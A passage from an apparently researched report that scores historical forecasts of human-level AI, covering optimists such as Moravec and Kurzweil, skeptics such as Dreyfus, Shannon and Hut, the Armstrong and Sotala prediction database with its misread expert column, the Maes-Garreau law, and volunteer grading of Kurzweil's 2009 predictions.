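The remaining disagreement is about reliability. Kurzweil's date will be right for desk work if three more years of progress make AI that succeeds half the time dependable enough for employers. He could miss by a decade if the last errors are the hardest to remove, as they were with driverless cars, even though machines passed the five-minute test four years early.

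| Year | Author | Book | Target | Due year | Confidence | Reasoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Moravec | *Mind Children* | Brain's computing speed in a $10 million supercomputer | 2009 | would, if the trend continues | Retina, price curve | met on time |
| 1988 | Moravec | same | Brain's computing speed in a $1,000 computer | 2030 | would, if the trend continues | same | met on time |
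| 1988 | Moravec | same | Human equivalence in machines | 2028 | believes | Hardware extrapolation | not yet due |
| 1988 | Moravec | same | Robots with human intelligence common | 2038 | "I believe" | same | not yet due |
| 1990 | Kurzweil | *The Age of Intelligent Machines* | Computer passes the Turing test | 2070 | will | Exponential progress | met on time |
| 1999 | Moravec | *Robot* | Human-level machines | 2040 | will | Hardware extrapolation | not yet due |
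| 1999 | Moravec | same | Machines surpass people | 2050 | will | same | not yet due |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | $1,000 computer matches the brain | 2019 | will | Count of connections, accelerating returns | failed |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | same | Software of intelligence largely mastered | 2029 | will | same | not yet due |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | *The Singularity Is Near* | Computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | will | same | met on time in short tests; bet still open |
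| 2005 | Kurzweil | same | Singularity | 2045 | will | same | not yet due |

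## Predictions of very long delays, or of never

Skeptics appeared in the popular press before most of the optimists. In February 1950, eight months before Turing's paper, The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* quoted Howard Aiken, who designed Harvard's Mark computers: "There is no substitute for the mathematician, and there never will be." Thomas J. Watson, the president of IBM, told the magazine much the same about scientists.

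Skeptics have made three claims that their readers, and sometimes they themselves, ran together:

- The methods of the day will not lead to human-level AI.
- Human-level AI is many decades away.
- No computer could ever reach it.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. For example, researchers on the wrong track might find the right one within five years, while those already on it might still have eighty years of work ahead.

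The five verdicts apply to skeptics' predictions with the conditions reversed. "Not within thirty years" is met on time if thirty years pass without human-level AI, and fails if someone builds it sooner. "Never" has no deadline, so it stays "not yet due" unless someone builds human-level AI, which would make it fail.

### No computer ever could

Aiken's reason was that a mathematician had to break every problem into additions and subtractions before a computer could start on it, which took a great deal of thought for a hard problem. This was true of every computer running in 1950, but it is no longer true, since OpenAI's model produced most of its October 2026 proofs from a single prompt. Aiken's "never" has therefore turned out to be wrong for proving theorems. It still holds for a mathematician's whole job, because people choose the problems and have to make sense of the answers.

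Mortimer Taube, a librarian, wrote one of the earliest books against AI in 1961. He relied mainly on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent set of formal rules that covers arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "these rules cannot prove G". If the rules proved G, they would prove something false, so they cannot prove it, and G is true. The philosopher J. R. Lucas stated the conclusion most clearly, also in 1961. He argued that a mind is not a computer, because a computer follows formal rules and cannot prove its own G, while a person can see that G is true.

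Muehlhauser replies to Taube that brains are intelligent without violating Gödel's theorem, so it is unclear why machines could not be. Armstrong and colleagues found that Lucas's version relies on the hidden assumption that a real program is a perfect logician that instantly knows everything its rules imply. Neither programs nor people are like that, and people hold contradictory beliefs and still function. Besides, a person can be sure that G is true only after confirming that the rules are consistent, which nobody could do for rules as complicated as a mind's. The theorem does limit what any formal system can prove, but that limit did not prevent the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, every step of which follows formal rules.

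Taube also argued that translation requires intuition, because the words of two languages don't match one to one, and that computers can't have intuition. He was right that the words don't match, but machines now translate well enough to refute his conclusion. He seemed to deny that machines could learn at all, though he admitted that some programs had learned to play checkers. Muehlhauser stopped reading after the first four chapters because he found them so unpersuasive.

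John Searle's objection differs because it concerns whether a machine really thinks. American Heritage quotes him comparing a computer model of the brain to a model of digestion, which doesn't digest anything. His argument would still stand if a machine could do every job in an office. It is too vague to score under this report's rules because Searle names no ability that anyone could check.

In CBS's 1960 television program *The Thinking Machine*, an unnamed scientist said he would not agree that machines think until he saw one "producing genuinely new things". Machines have now done so. Another scientist on the program confidently expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years, but none had appeared by 1975.

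### The methods of the day

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had attended the Dartmouth conference and thought machine intelligence possible. At a panel discussion in 1961 he explained why he doubted that the computers of the time would achieve it. A computer can imitate any machine that someone can describe completely, so in principle it could imitate a brain, but imitation is slow and nobody could describe the brain completely. Brains tolerate many faulty parts, whereas one wrong connection will usually make a computer malfunction. A computer also takes one small step at a time, while many neurons are active at once. Shannon suspected that pattern recognition and translation might need "a different type of computer", in which no single component has an identifiable function.

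Shannon's description fits modern neural networks reasonably well, since their knowledge is spread over billions of numbers. He was wrong only about the equipment, because the networks run on digital chips, although these chips perform thousands of calculations at once. In 1963 he added that he did not expect much that was spectacular from simulated nerve cells "within the next decade or two" unless neurophysiology made a real breakthrough. No spectacular results had come by 1983, so his forecast was correct.

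The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the longest and angriest case. According to Brey (2001), RAND, a research institute in California, recruited him through his brother Stuart, who worked there, to assess the research led by Newell and Simon. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) described dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty in each of game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in the ten years since the first automatic dictionary, with little to show for it. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems of school geometry, had written that hardly an expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but in 1963 they were not doing so.

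Dreyfus used the example of betting on a horse race to explain the difficulty. A gambler normally considers the horse's age, its jockey and its past results. Occasionally something else decides the race, such as an allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A program would never finish checking every such possibility, but if it ignored them it would sometimes miss the one that mattered. Dreyfus thought people keep these possibilities at the edge of their attention without listing them.

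He then sorted intelligent activities by how much they depend on context. Computers could handle rote association and simple formal games such as tic-tac-toe, but only a little of chess and hard mathematics. For riddles, translation and the recognition of distorted patterns, his chart listed the suitable kind of program as "None". Progress on these would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only example.

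Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, replied in a furious draft, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He objected that human gamblers miss the goldenrod allergy too, so Dreyfus was faulting machines for not being superhuman. He added that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a computer with a million times the capacity might do. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and *The New Yorker* and other magazines had gleefully repeated his story of a program that lost to a ten-year-old. Papert arranged a game between Dreyfus and MIT's new chess program, and Dreyfus lost badly.

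Dreyfus was nevertheless right about the methods of the 1960s. Hand-written rules and guided search did not lead to general intelligence, and the historian Daniel Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes, found that at the end of the 1970s the intelligent machine seemed no closer than it had a decade earlier. But Dreyfus was wrong about digital computers. Wollowski (2024) judged in the lecture slides *Alchemy and AI* that neural networks already outperformed people in three of the four research fields Dreyfus had called stagnant, all but problem solving. Since then, machines have solved famous problems in mathematics, though they are still unreliable on everyday ones.

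Muehlhauser also defends Dreyfus on this point. He thinks Dreyfus used "digital computer" loosely, to mean a computer programmed by the methods of the time. That reading is hard to sustain, because Dreyfus wrote in a follow-up article, which Papert quotes, that intelligent behavior "cannot be exhibited by a certain kind of computer", and he named the digital computer as that kind. He also argued that the machine itself could deal only with discrete, unambiguous data. The argument is flawed because a definite number can represent a degree of likeness. A network that rates a blurred shape 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "dog" is handling an ambiguous picture with exact arithmetic. Papert came close to this answer in 1968, when he noted that a determinate symbol can stand for an indeterminate quantity.

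Historians disagree about how much credit Dreyfus deserves. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, then read the 1965 report and found it largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". Crevier's history gave Muehlhauser a similar impression, and Armstrong and colleagues call the work "very prescient". Pamela McCorduck's history gave Muehlhauser the opposite impression, that Dreyfus was badly informed, argued poorly, and was rightly ignored by AI researchers. The chess game supports the criticism that he was badly informed. But he was much more accurate than his opponents on the question they disputed, whether the research program of the 1960s was close to its limits.

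Dreyfus presented the case to a wider public in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. The 1992 edition was titled *What Computers Still Can't Do*.

### Many decades off

In the same 1963 article, Shannon addressed the fear that machines might become smarter than people and take over. Judging from the "I.Q. level" of existing machines, he thought this was "a long way in the future", if it ever happened. He gave no year, but sixty-three years later no machine surpasses people at everything, so he was right on almost any reading of "a long way". He also warned that forecasters tend to be too conservative, because they extend straight lines while technology grows exponentially.

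By 1984 Shannon was more hopeful. *The Man-Machines*, a chapter in a biography of him, lists the goals he proposed for 2001: a computer chess champion, a poem by a computer in *The New Yorker*, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a program that picked stocks very profitably. The chess champion came four years early and the proof 25 years late. He did not expect a computer to pass the Turing test in his lifetime, and none had when he died in 2001.

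John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, began his remarks at the 1961 panel by saying he was no expert on computers. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false" because he assumed that computers would stay as they were. Minsky then said that an IBM 704 with a larger memory might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, although he doubted it, and offered to bet that a 704 could read print faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" and added that he did not know what was going to happen. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as a 704.

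Pierce therefore made no prediction that can be scored. Muehlhauser guesses that if he had studied the question seriously for a week or so at the time, his own views would have been closer to those of Shannon and Pierce than to those of Simon and Minsky. In 1966 a government committee that Pierce chaired did forecast that no machine translation of general scientific text was "in immediate prospect". The forecast was right, and the US government canceled its funding for translation projects.

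In 1977 McCarthy predicted human-level AI in "five to 500 years," or between 1982 and 2477. He didn't say how likely he thought each part of that range was. If every year was equally likely, the median is 2229, and the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2026 was about 9 percent. If each doubling of the wait had the same probability, the median wait is √(5 × 500), or 50 years, which gives 2027, and the chance by the end of 2026 was about one half. He may not have meant the figures seriously, since in 1978 he gave the same range for domestic robots. Minsky later cited a nearly identical range when he disowned the *Life* quotation.

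The skeptics' clearest failure was a prediction about the board game Go. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the *New York Times* reporter George Johnson asked Piet Hut, a Princeton astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, about computers' prospects at the game. "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," Hut replied, "maybe even longer." He had good evidence, since a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program within a few months.

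Hut's estimate of a century was reasonable for a program that played Go as Deep Blue played chess. A Go player has about 250 legal moves, against about 30 in chess, so looking twelve moves ahead takes (250 ÷ 30)¹² times as much work in Go as in chess. By a rough calculation, that requires about 37 doublings of computing power, which would take 55 to 73 years at one doubling every 18 to 24 months. Programs were also much worse at judging a Go position than a chess position.

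About ten years later, Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* reported a new algorithm that could take on strong human players. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from millions of human moves, then from games against itself, and used what it had learned to decide which moves to examine. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. The win over Lee came nineteen years after Hut predicted a wait of a hundred. "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction," Hut wrote to Johnson, whose follow-up article appeared in India in the Deccan Herald.

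Johnson himself had predicted in 1997 that a computer victory at Go would be a sign of AI "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing", but he withdrew the prediction in 2016. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told him that AlphaGo could not transfer its skill even to a similar game with different rules. Johnson and Hut had both assumed that Go required something like general human intuition, the same mistake that early AI researchers had made about chess.

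### Why skeptics are hard to score

One machine with human-level intelligence would refute a prediction of "never", but no amount of waiting can confirm it. A prediction of "someday" can be confirmed but not refuted. In the early 1960s, Edward Feigenbaum and a colleague asked whether there was any reason to think that computers would never reach human intelligence, and answered "None whatever". Dreyfus parodied the passage by rewriting it as the words of a fifteenth-century alchemist who saw no reason why he should never find the philosopher's stone. The parody is fair, because we can't infer when, or whether, a method will work from the lack of a proof that it can't.

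Long waits are also weaker evidence for "never" than they seem. Suppose one forecaster says human-level AI will never arrive and another gives it a 2 percent chance each year. Fifty years without it would be certain if the first were right and have a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) if the second were right, so such a wait favors "never" by less than three to one.

Skeptical predictions are also easier to get right, so skeptics should be compared with people who made predictions at the same time. Shannon does well in that comparison, because Good and Minsky were looking at the same machines in the early 1960s and expected far more of them. Hut does not, because the method that proved his prediction wrong came within two decades.

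| Year | Speaker | Outlet | Claim | Due year | Confidence | Reasoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Aiken | *Saturday Evening Post* | No substitute for the mathematician | never ends | "never will be" | People must break problems into steps | failed for proofs; otherwise not yet due |
| 1961 | Taube | Book | Machines cannot translate well | never ends | cannot | Translation needs intuition | failed |
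| 1963 | Shannon | Article | Nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells | 1983 | "I do not expect" | Too little known about the brain | met on time |
| 1963 | Shannon | same | Machines smarter than people are far off | none | "a long way" | Weakness of existing programs | met on time on almost any reading |
| 1965 | Dreyfus | RAND paper | 1960s methods are near their limit | none | "suggest" | Early success, then stagnation | met on time on almost any reading |
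| 1965 | Dreyfus | same | Digital computers cannot handle everyday language | never ends | "must await" other computers | Meaning depends on context | failed |
| 1966 | Pierce's committee | Government report | No machine translation of scientific text soon | none | plain statement | Results so far | met on time on any reading |
| 1977 | McCarthy | Press interview | Human-level AI in 5 to 500 years | 2477 | "I believe" | Needs conceptual breakthroughs | not yet due |
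| 1997 | Hut | *New York Times* | No computer beats humans at Go for a century | 2097 | may | Too many moves to search | failed in 2016 |

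## Collections of predictions and what their statistics show

Famous predictions are a biased sample, because people repeat the ones that failed badly and a few that did better than expected, like Dreyfus's, and forget the ordinary ones. Learning how forecasters do in general requires gathering every prediction a search can find and compiling statistics on them. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) did this for human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. One of their main results later turned out to come from a misread spreadsheet column.

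### How 257 predictions became 95 dates

Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Singularity Institute paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search for predictions about AI from 1950 onward. They found 257, including philosophical claims such as "computers can't think because they don't have bodies". Only 95 gave anything Armstrong could treat as a date for human-level AI.

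Armstrong read extracts from these and reduced each one to a single "median" year, using the following rules:

- For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- For a year with a 50 percent probability, he took that year.
- For a group of experts, he took the median expert's answer.
- For a machine somewhat below or above human level, he used the speaker's date without adjusting it.

The midpoint rule can change a prediction a good deal. It turns Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 into 2017, which has passed, although the window itself has four years left. "Within thirty years" is harder to convert, because Armstrong had to decide whether it meant a range, with a midpoint fifteen years away, or an end date thirty years away. He published the data and invited others to make their own estimates.

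Armstrong (2012) also explained in *How We're Predicting AI*, a talk on the study, that he had so little data that he kept any prediction whose target was in the general vicinity of human-level AI. His chart includes Turing's forecast for 2000, which only required a machine to fool three judges in ten. It also includes his own 2007 prediction of 2207, which he no longer believed by 2012.

The two researchers did not sort the 95 predictions by outlet, so their paper does not show how many came from newspapers, magazines and popular books. In *AI timeline predictions*, his first account of the data, Armstrong described 33 of the predictors as "journalists, writers and such". That would mean popular writers made about a third of the predictions, but the figure comes from the misread column. The database includes Darrach's *Life* article and predictions by Kurzweil and Moravec. But Wang and Potter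 searched the online literature, which favors people who wrote on the internet over those who wrote for magazines that existed only on paper.

### Always twenty years away

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always about twenty years away, which is soon enough to make the subject worth working on and late enough for the forecaster to have retired by then. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the twenty-year pattern. Of the 62 predictions they labeled "expert", 21 (34 percent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39 percent) they labeled "non-expert".

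In total, 34 of the 95 predictions fall in the ten-year band around twenty years ahead. Twelve predictions looked more than 75 years ahead. If the other 83 had been spread evenly over 75 years, about eleven would have landed in any given ten-year band, so the predictions do cluster. It is much less clear that a bias causes the clustering. Twenty years is a natural guess for someone who thinks the problem is hard but solvable, and AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* found weak evidence of a peak around twenty years and little evidence that any bias causes it. The midpoint rule may also add to the peak, since it can turn "within forty years" into twenty.

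Fifteen of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012, most of them made before the AI winter. Their time horizons were similar to those of the predictions still open, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the newer forecasters were probably making the same mistakes. This is the paper's weakest inference, because fifteen cases are too few to establish a pattern. If five of them fell in the 16-to-25-year band, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 12 to 62 percent. A prediction also isn't wrong just because it has the same horizon as earlier ones that failed. If forecasters in every decade say human-level AI is twenty years away, most of them will be wrong, but those who say it twenty years before it arrives will be right.

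The forecasters' disagreement is better evidence of error. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. When Armstrong and colleagues returned to the data in 2014, they found a standard deviation of 26 years even after dropping every date beyond 2100. If one person says 2030 and another says 2080, at least one of them is off by 25 years or more. AI Impacts fairly replies that the predictions could still be informative as a group, because people who disagree widely may be scattered around the right answer.

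A better test of these predictions will be possible within four years. The median of Armstrong's 95 dates is 2030, so about half of them will have passed by then, compared with 15 when he and Sotala counted.

### Do forecasters predict their own rescue?

Another popular explanation is that forecasters choose dates they hope to live to see. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. In a 1993 talk she compared the dates they gave for this with the years in which they would turn seventy, and the dates matched. The *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly turned this into a general rule in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 essay on his blog, The Technium, and named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. The "law" holds that most favorable predictions about technology fall just within the forecaster's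 own lifetime.

Maes had not kept her data or written up the talk, so Kelly had little evidence beyond his own search for predictions of the singularity. About half of the predictions he found put it within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming everyone lives to 100. This is a much weaker pattern than predicted dates clustering just before the forecaster's death.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the stronger version of the law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate when the speaker would die. Only 12 of the 55 predicted dates, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the speaker's expected death. In an earlier count, 6 of 37 did. Some matches would occur by luck in a window that wide, so neither result gives the law much support.

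A second test compares people's ages with how far away they placed human-level AI. If they expected it at the end of their lives, a 30-year-old would put it about fifty years away and a 70-year-old about ten, which would produce a strong negative correlation. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, which is practically zero.

Some individual cases fit the Maes-Garreau law. Kurzweil, born in 1948, will be 81 in 2029, the year he predicts for human-level AI, and he has said openly that he wants to live much longer. One such case is enough to sustain a stereotype. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* also points out that Maes was studying predictions about copying minds into computers, which might save the forecaster's life. Human-level AI alone would not, so she may have been right about her colleagues even though the law fails for AI in general.

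### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) claimed that experts and non-experts gave the same dates, which suggested that expertise did not help people make these predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert.

The dataset had eight columns for how each person had arrived at a prediction, including a causal model, a philosophical argument and "expert authority". In the "expert authority" column, 62 predictions had a mark and 33 did not, matching the sizes of the paper's two groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

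"Expert authority" apparently covered both experts who gave a gut feeling without reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts told them. Darrach, a magazine writer, therefore counted as an expert, while Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of AI, did not. Five people, including Good, Moravec and Kurzweil, were in both groups, so the study was partly comparing them with themselves. Repeated names made up only a little over 10 percent of the data, and Grace noticed about ten entries that were clearly in the wrong group. But the two groups were not the ones the paper described, so they don't support its finding about experts. The 2014 paper repeated that finding, with standard deviations of 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else, and those figures have the same problem.

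People who appealed to authority gave much the same dates as people who offered a model or an argument, a less striking finding that still holds. Grace didn't find this surprising, since Kurzweil's date barely changes whether or not he mentions computer hardware.

The comparison between experts and the public would have been weak even with the right labels. The two groups differed by 5 percentage points, but with 62 and 33 predictions, the gap would need to be about 20 points before it was unlikely to be due to chance. Agreement between the groups also wouldn't show that experts know nothing, because members of the public may have got their dates from experts.

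Armstrong redid the count for Grace's post, sorting people into four groups by what they worked on. The table gives his figures and median dates from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the same collection. "AGI researchers" are the minority of AI researchers who worked directly on general intelligence.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
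|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups now look different, with AGI researchers and futurists optimistic, other AI researchers less so, and everyone else much more pessimistic. But the percentages fit groups of only 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so the 13 percent for "others" is one prediction out of eight. A gap as large as the one between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the first column (7 of 13 against 6 of 22) would occur by chance about one time in six.

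Even if the difference between groups is solid, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* notes that one group may know more than another, or that optimists may be more likely to join it. The second explanation is very plausible for AGI researchers, since few people would spend a career on a machine they didn't expect until 2101. Machines now pass for human in conversation and prove famous theorems, which makes 2101 look much too late, while 2030 and 2033 could still prove right. Events so far favor the optimists' dates, but they don't show that the optimists had a good method for choosing them.

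### The revised set of 65

AI Impacts also cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65. It removed duplicates, large survey results, entries not about general intelligence, some data collected in a biased way, and repeat predictions by the same person made less than ten years apart. It then added a few predictions that the first search had missed.

It also replaced Armstrong's single median year with two measures:

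- the latest year at which the speaker implied that human-level AI would still be unlikely
- the earliest year by which the speaker implied that it would be likely

A prediction of "about 2045" is recorded as 2045 on both measures, while "not by 2080" is recorded as 2080 on the first measure and has no value on the second. Under this method, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" receive the same date, whereas Armstrong's midpoint rule could put them fifty years apart. A weakness of the method is that someone who says AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000. The median was 2033 on the first measure and 2037 on the second. The mean was 2067 on both, raised by a few extremely late dates.

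AI Impacts used these dates to test whether horizons had changed over the decades. If forecasters as a group had kept predicting the same date, later predictions would have shorter horizons, so the correlation between the year of a prediction and its horizon would be strongly negative. If they had always said "twenty or thirty years", there would be no correlation. AI Impacts found a correlation of 0.13, so the year of a prediction accounts for less than 2 percent (0.13 squared) of the variation in how far ahead people looked. Open Philanthropy estimated by eye, from a chart of the same data, that the median forecast had moved later by about one year per calendar year.

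This is consistent with the joke, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because most of the 65 predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which leaves little time for opinion to shift.

All six predictions made before 1980 have horizons below the median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would do so would be 1 in 64. AI Impacts concluded that the early forecasters were probably more optimistic than later ones.

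The calculation assumes that the six predictors formed their views independently, but the early AI researchers knew one another and shared the same reasons for hope, such as the first programs for chess and theorem proving. If the six amount to four independent opinions, the figure is (1/2)⁴, or about 6 percent. AI Impacts would presumably also have remarked on six unusually long horizons, and allowing for that possibility doubles the original 1.6 percent to 3.1 percent. The conclusion is still probably right, because the printed record from the 1950s and 1960s also supports it.

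### Three circles of people

Muehlhauser asked whose predictions these were, and sorted the 65 into four categories:

- 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, all before 1971.
- 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who met in the 1990s on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat.
- 23 came from interviews that a blogger, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012.
- 29 were "other".

These counts add up to 75, not 65. Muehlhauser also writes that the first three categories cover about 70 percent of the collection. They contain 46 predictions, which is 71 percent of 65 but 61 percent of 75, so the total of 65 is probably right and "29" should probably be 19.

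Kruel's interviews make up more than a third of the set. He spoke to a varied group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. But most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website created by MIRI, which also paid for the search. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, had been an active member of Extropy Chat. The searchers mostly found predictions that were easy for them to find, and Muehlhauser suspects that people with friends in machine learning would have compiled a fairly different list.

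These statistics don't show what AI researchers in general believed, because people with exciting dates are more likely to publish them. Surveys of similar people give dates roughly a decade later. The statistics are even weaker evidence of what the public was reading, because the collection counts a wire story and a post on Extropy Chat equally, although a newspaper reader in 1995 was far more likely to see the wire story.

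The dated predictions also leave out the strongest skeptics. Of the original 257 entries, 162 had no usable date, and these included claims that human-level AI was impossible. Armstrong noticed that such claims had become rarer since the early years, while predictions of "a century or two" had appeared. Before the 1990s, nobody in the database gave a horizon of more than fifty years. Because the charts include a skeptic who said "in 200 years" in 2005 but not one who said "never" in 1965, horizons could seem to grow when skeptics had only changed their wording. The omission also makes the early decades look more optimistic than they were.

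Some entries may also be wrong. Muehlhauser reports that much of the collection was put together without the original publications, and that he often found discrepancies when he looked them up. Such problems can be serious. For example, a list of quotations would not show that Minsky denied saying "three to eight years", the prediction *Life* attributed to him.

The collection also has no counterpart for other technologies to compare it with. If predictions about those technologies also cluster around twenty years, the pattern reflects forecasting in general and has little to do with AI. Open Philanthropy suggested checking predictions about long-range missiles, space flight, self-driving cars and quantum computers. When an audience member at Armstrong's talk asked whether he had tried something similar, he said he would like to, but had no convenient database for other fields.

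### Why the dates should be poor anyway

Armstrong and Sotala's second argument did not depend on the spreadsheet. The psychologist James Shanteau had compared the kinds of work that experts do well and badly, and found that the task mattered more than the person. Experts do well when the task repeats, when they can break it into parts, when they agree on what they are looking at, and above all when they quickly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster, for example, finds out the next day, several hundred times a year.

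People predicting human-level AI had almost none of these advantages. The event would happen only once, nobody had built such a machine, and the forecaster might die before the answer came. Armstrong and Sotala found only one clearly favorable feature of the task, which is that everyone expects some errors.

Forecasters can improve their chances of being right by splitting the question into parts and making smaller predictions that they can check sooner. Moravec did this when he predicted prices for computing power, but most people in the database did not. Armstrong told his audience that far too many predictions amounted to a feeling that it would be wrong to expect AI to take longer than thirty years.

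Experts who analyze a problem carefully can still make poor predictions about it. Armstrong and colleagues looked at the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and the IBM engineer Nathaniel Rochester wrote in 1955. The four were well qualified to make predictions. They had years of experience with computing machinery, had divided the problem into parts, and knew about difficulties such as the amount of computation exhaustive search requires. They expected ten people to make a "significant advance" on at least one of these parts, such as getting machines to use language, in a single summer. Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, was much closer to the truth in 1965. The Dartmouth group had learned from working on problems such as calculation and logic, and had no way of knowing that ordinary language would be so much harder.

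### Steady work and insight

The most useful idea in the paper is a distinction between two kinds of progress. One kind, which Armstrong and Sotala call "grind", needs only enough people and money for long enough, and outsiders can predict it quite well. Armstrong's example was the next Hollywood blockbuster, whose release date anyone can estimate from how long earlier films took. The growth of computing power is the largest example, and it follows a smooth curve because the efforts of many thousands of engineers average out.

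Other goals need an insight that nobody has had yet. Past projects are little help in predicting when these goals will be reached, because nobody knows how much work remains. Armstrong and Sotala give the Riemann hypothesis as an example. Mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve a major problem, and human-level AI could be even harder to predict, because with the Riemann hypothesis they at least know exactly what they have to prove.

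Their complaint about hardware extrapolation follows from this. The argument Armstrong summed up as "Moore's law, hence AI" assumes that human-level AI needs only steady work, and its dates look precise because it leaves out the part that needs insight. They accepted such a prediction only if the forecaster could show that no new ideas were necessary. They thought that scanning a human brain in fine detail and simulating it on a computer came close, because the steps are mostly engineering. Even so, when Armstrong's colleague Anders Sandberg ran simulations of when this might happen, the likely dates were spread over the whole century.

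Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, fourteen years after the paper. The example's main point held up very well. Even a week before the proof, the forecasters Mowshowitz mentions were off by nine years. Häggström calls the proof a "huge surprise", although OpenAI had released hundreds of solutions to open problems six weeks earlier. Armstrong and Sotala had suggested that the age of the hypothesis hinted that a proof was not close. That was sensible in 2012, but the same reasoning would have supported the same conclusion on the morning the proof was announced.

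How the proof came about is harder to fit into their scheme. Alpöge guided Claude for months, but Claude is itself largely a product of steady work adding computing power and training data. That work also required new ideas, such as the transformer. Once people had those ideas, money and engineering produced an insight that mathematicians had missed for 167 years. The hardware forecasters were therefore less naive than the paper made them look, although they could not have known it.

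In 2012, Armstrong himself estimated an 80 percent chance that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 100 years, or between 2017 and 2112. When someone asked whether more uncertainty meant expecting AI later, he said no, because a crucial insight might also arrive tomorrow.

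## Forecasters graded prediction by prediction

A prediction of human-level AI yields only one result, which is very little to judge a forecaster by. Some popular authors also predicted smaller, intermediate developments, and Ray Kurzweil predicted the most. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) makes hundreds of statements about life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and the predictions for 2009 and 2019 have come due. Graders' estimates of his share of correct predictions range from 3 to 94 percent.

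### The predictions for 2009

Armstrong first picked ten of the statements about 2009 at random and judged five more or less true, four more or less false and one impossible to classify. He didn't want to rely on one grader, so he asked for volunteers on LessWrong and on Reddit's futurology forum. According to *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013), he split Kurzweil's text into 172 statements and sent each volunteer the full list in a different random order. They graded as many as they liked on a scale from 1 (true) through 3 (cannot decide) to 5 (false). Eighteen people signed up, and nine returned a total of 531 judgments, about three per statement.

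Armstrong gave Kurzweil two extra years, so a statement passed if it was true by 2011. The volunteers were to read vague words such as "routinely" as a reader in 1999 would have, and not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt. They were also not to mark him down for obvious predictions, so "Computers will get faster" would count as true.

In *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (Armstrong, 2013), 42 percent of the volunteers' judgments were "true" or "weakly true" and 46 percent were "false" or "weakly false". Weighting each volunteer equally, instead of each judgment, barely changed these figures. A second group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, was harsher, with 30 percent of judgments true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. These volunteers could choose which statements to grade, and nobody told them to judge each one separately, so false statements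 in a paragraph may have lowered the grades of accurate ones.

Armstrong called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", and argued that even 30 percent was far better than chance. A reader asked what the chance rate was, and nobody had a good answer. Some of Kurzweil's predictions were bold and others were safe, such as that China would be a powerful economic player. A proper baseline would need predictions that other people made in 1999, graded by the same volunteers.

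### The predictions for 2019

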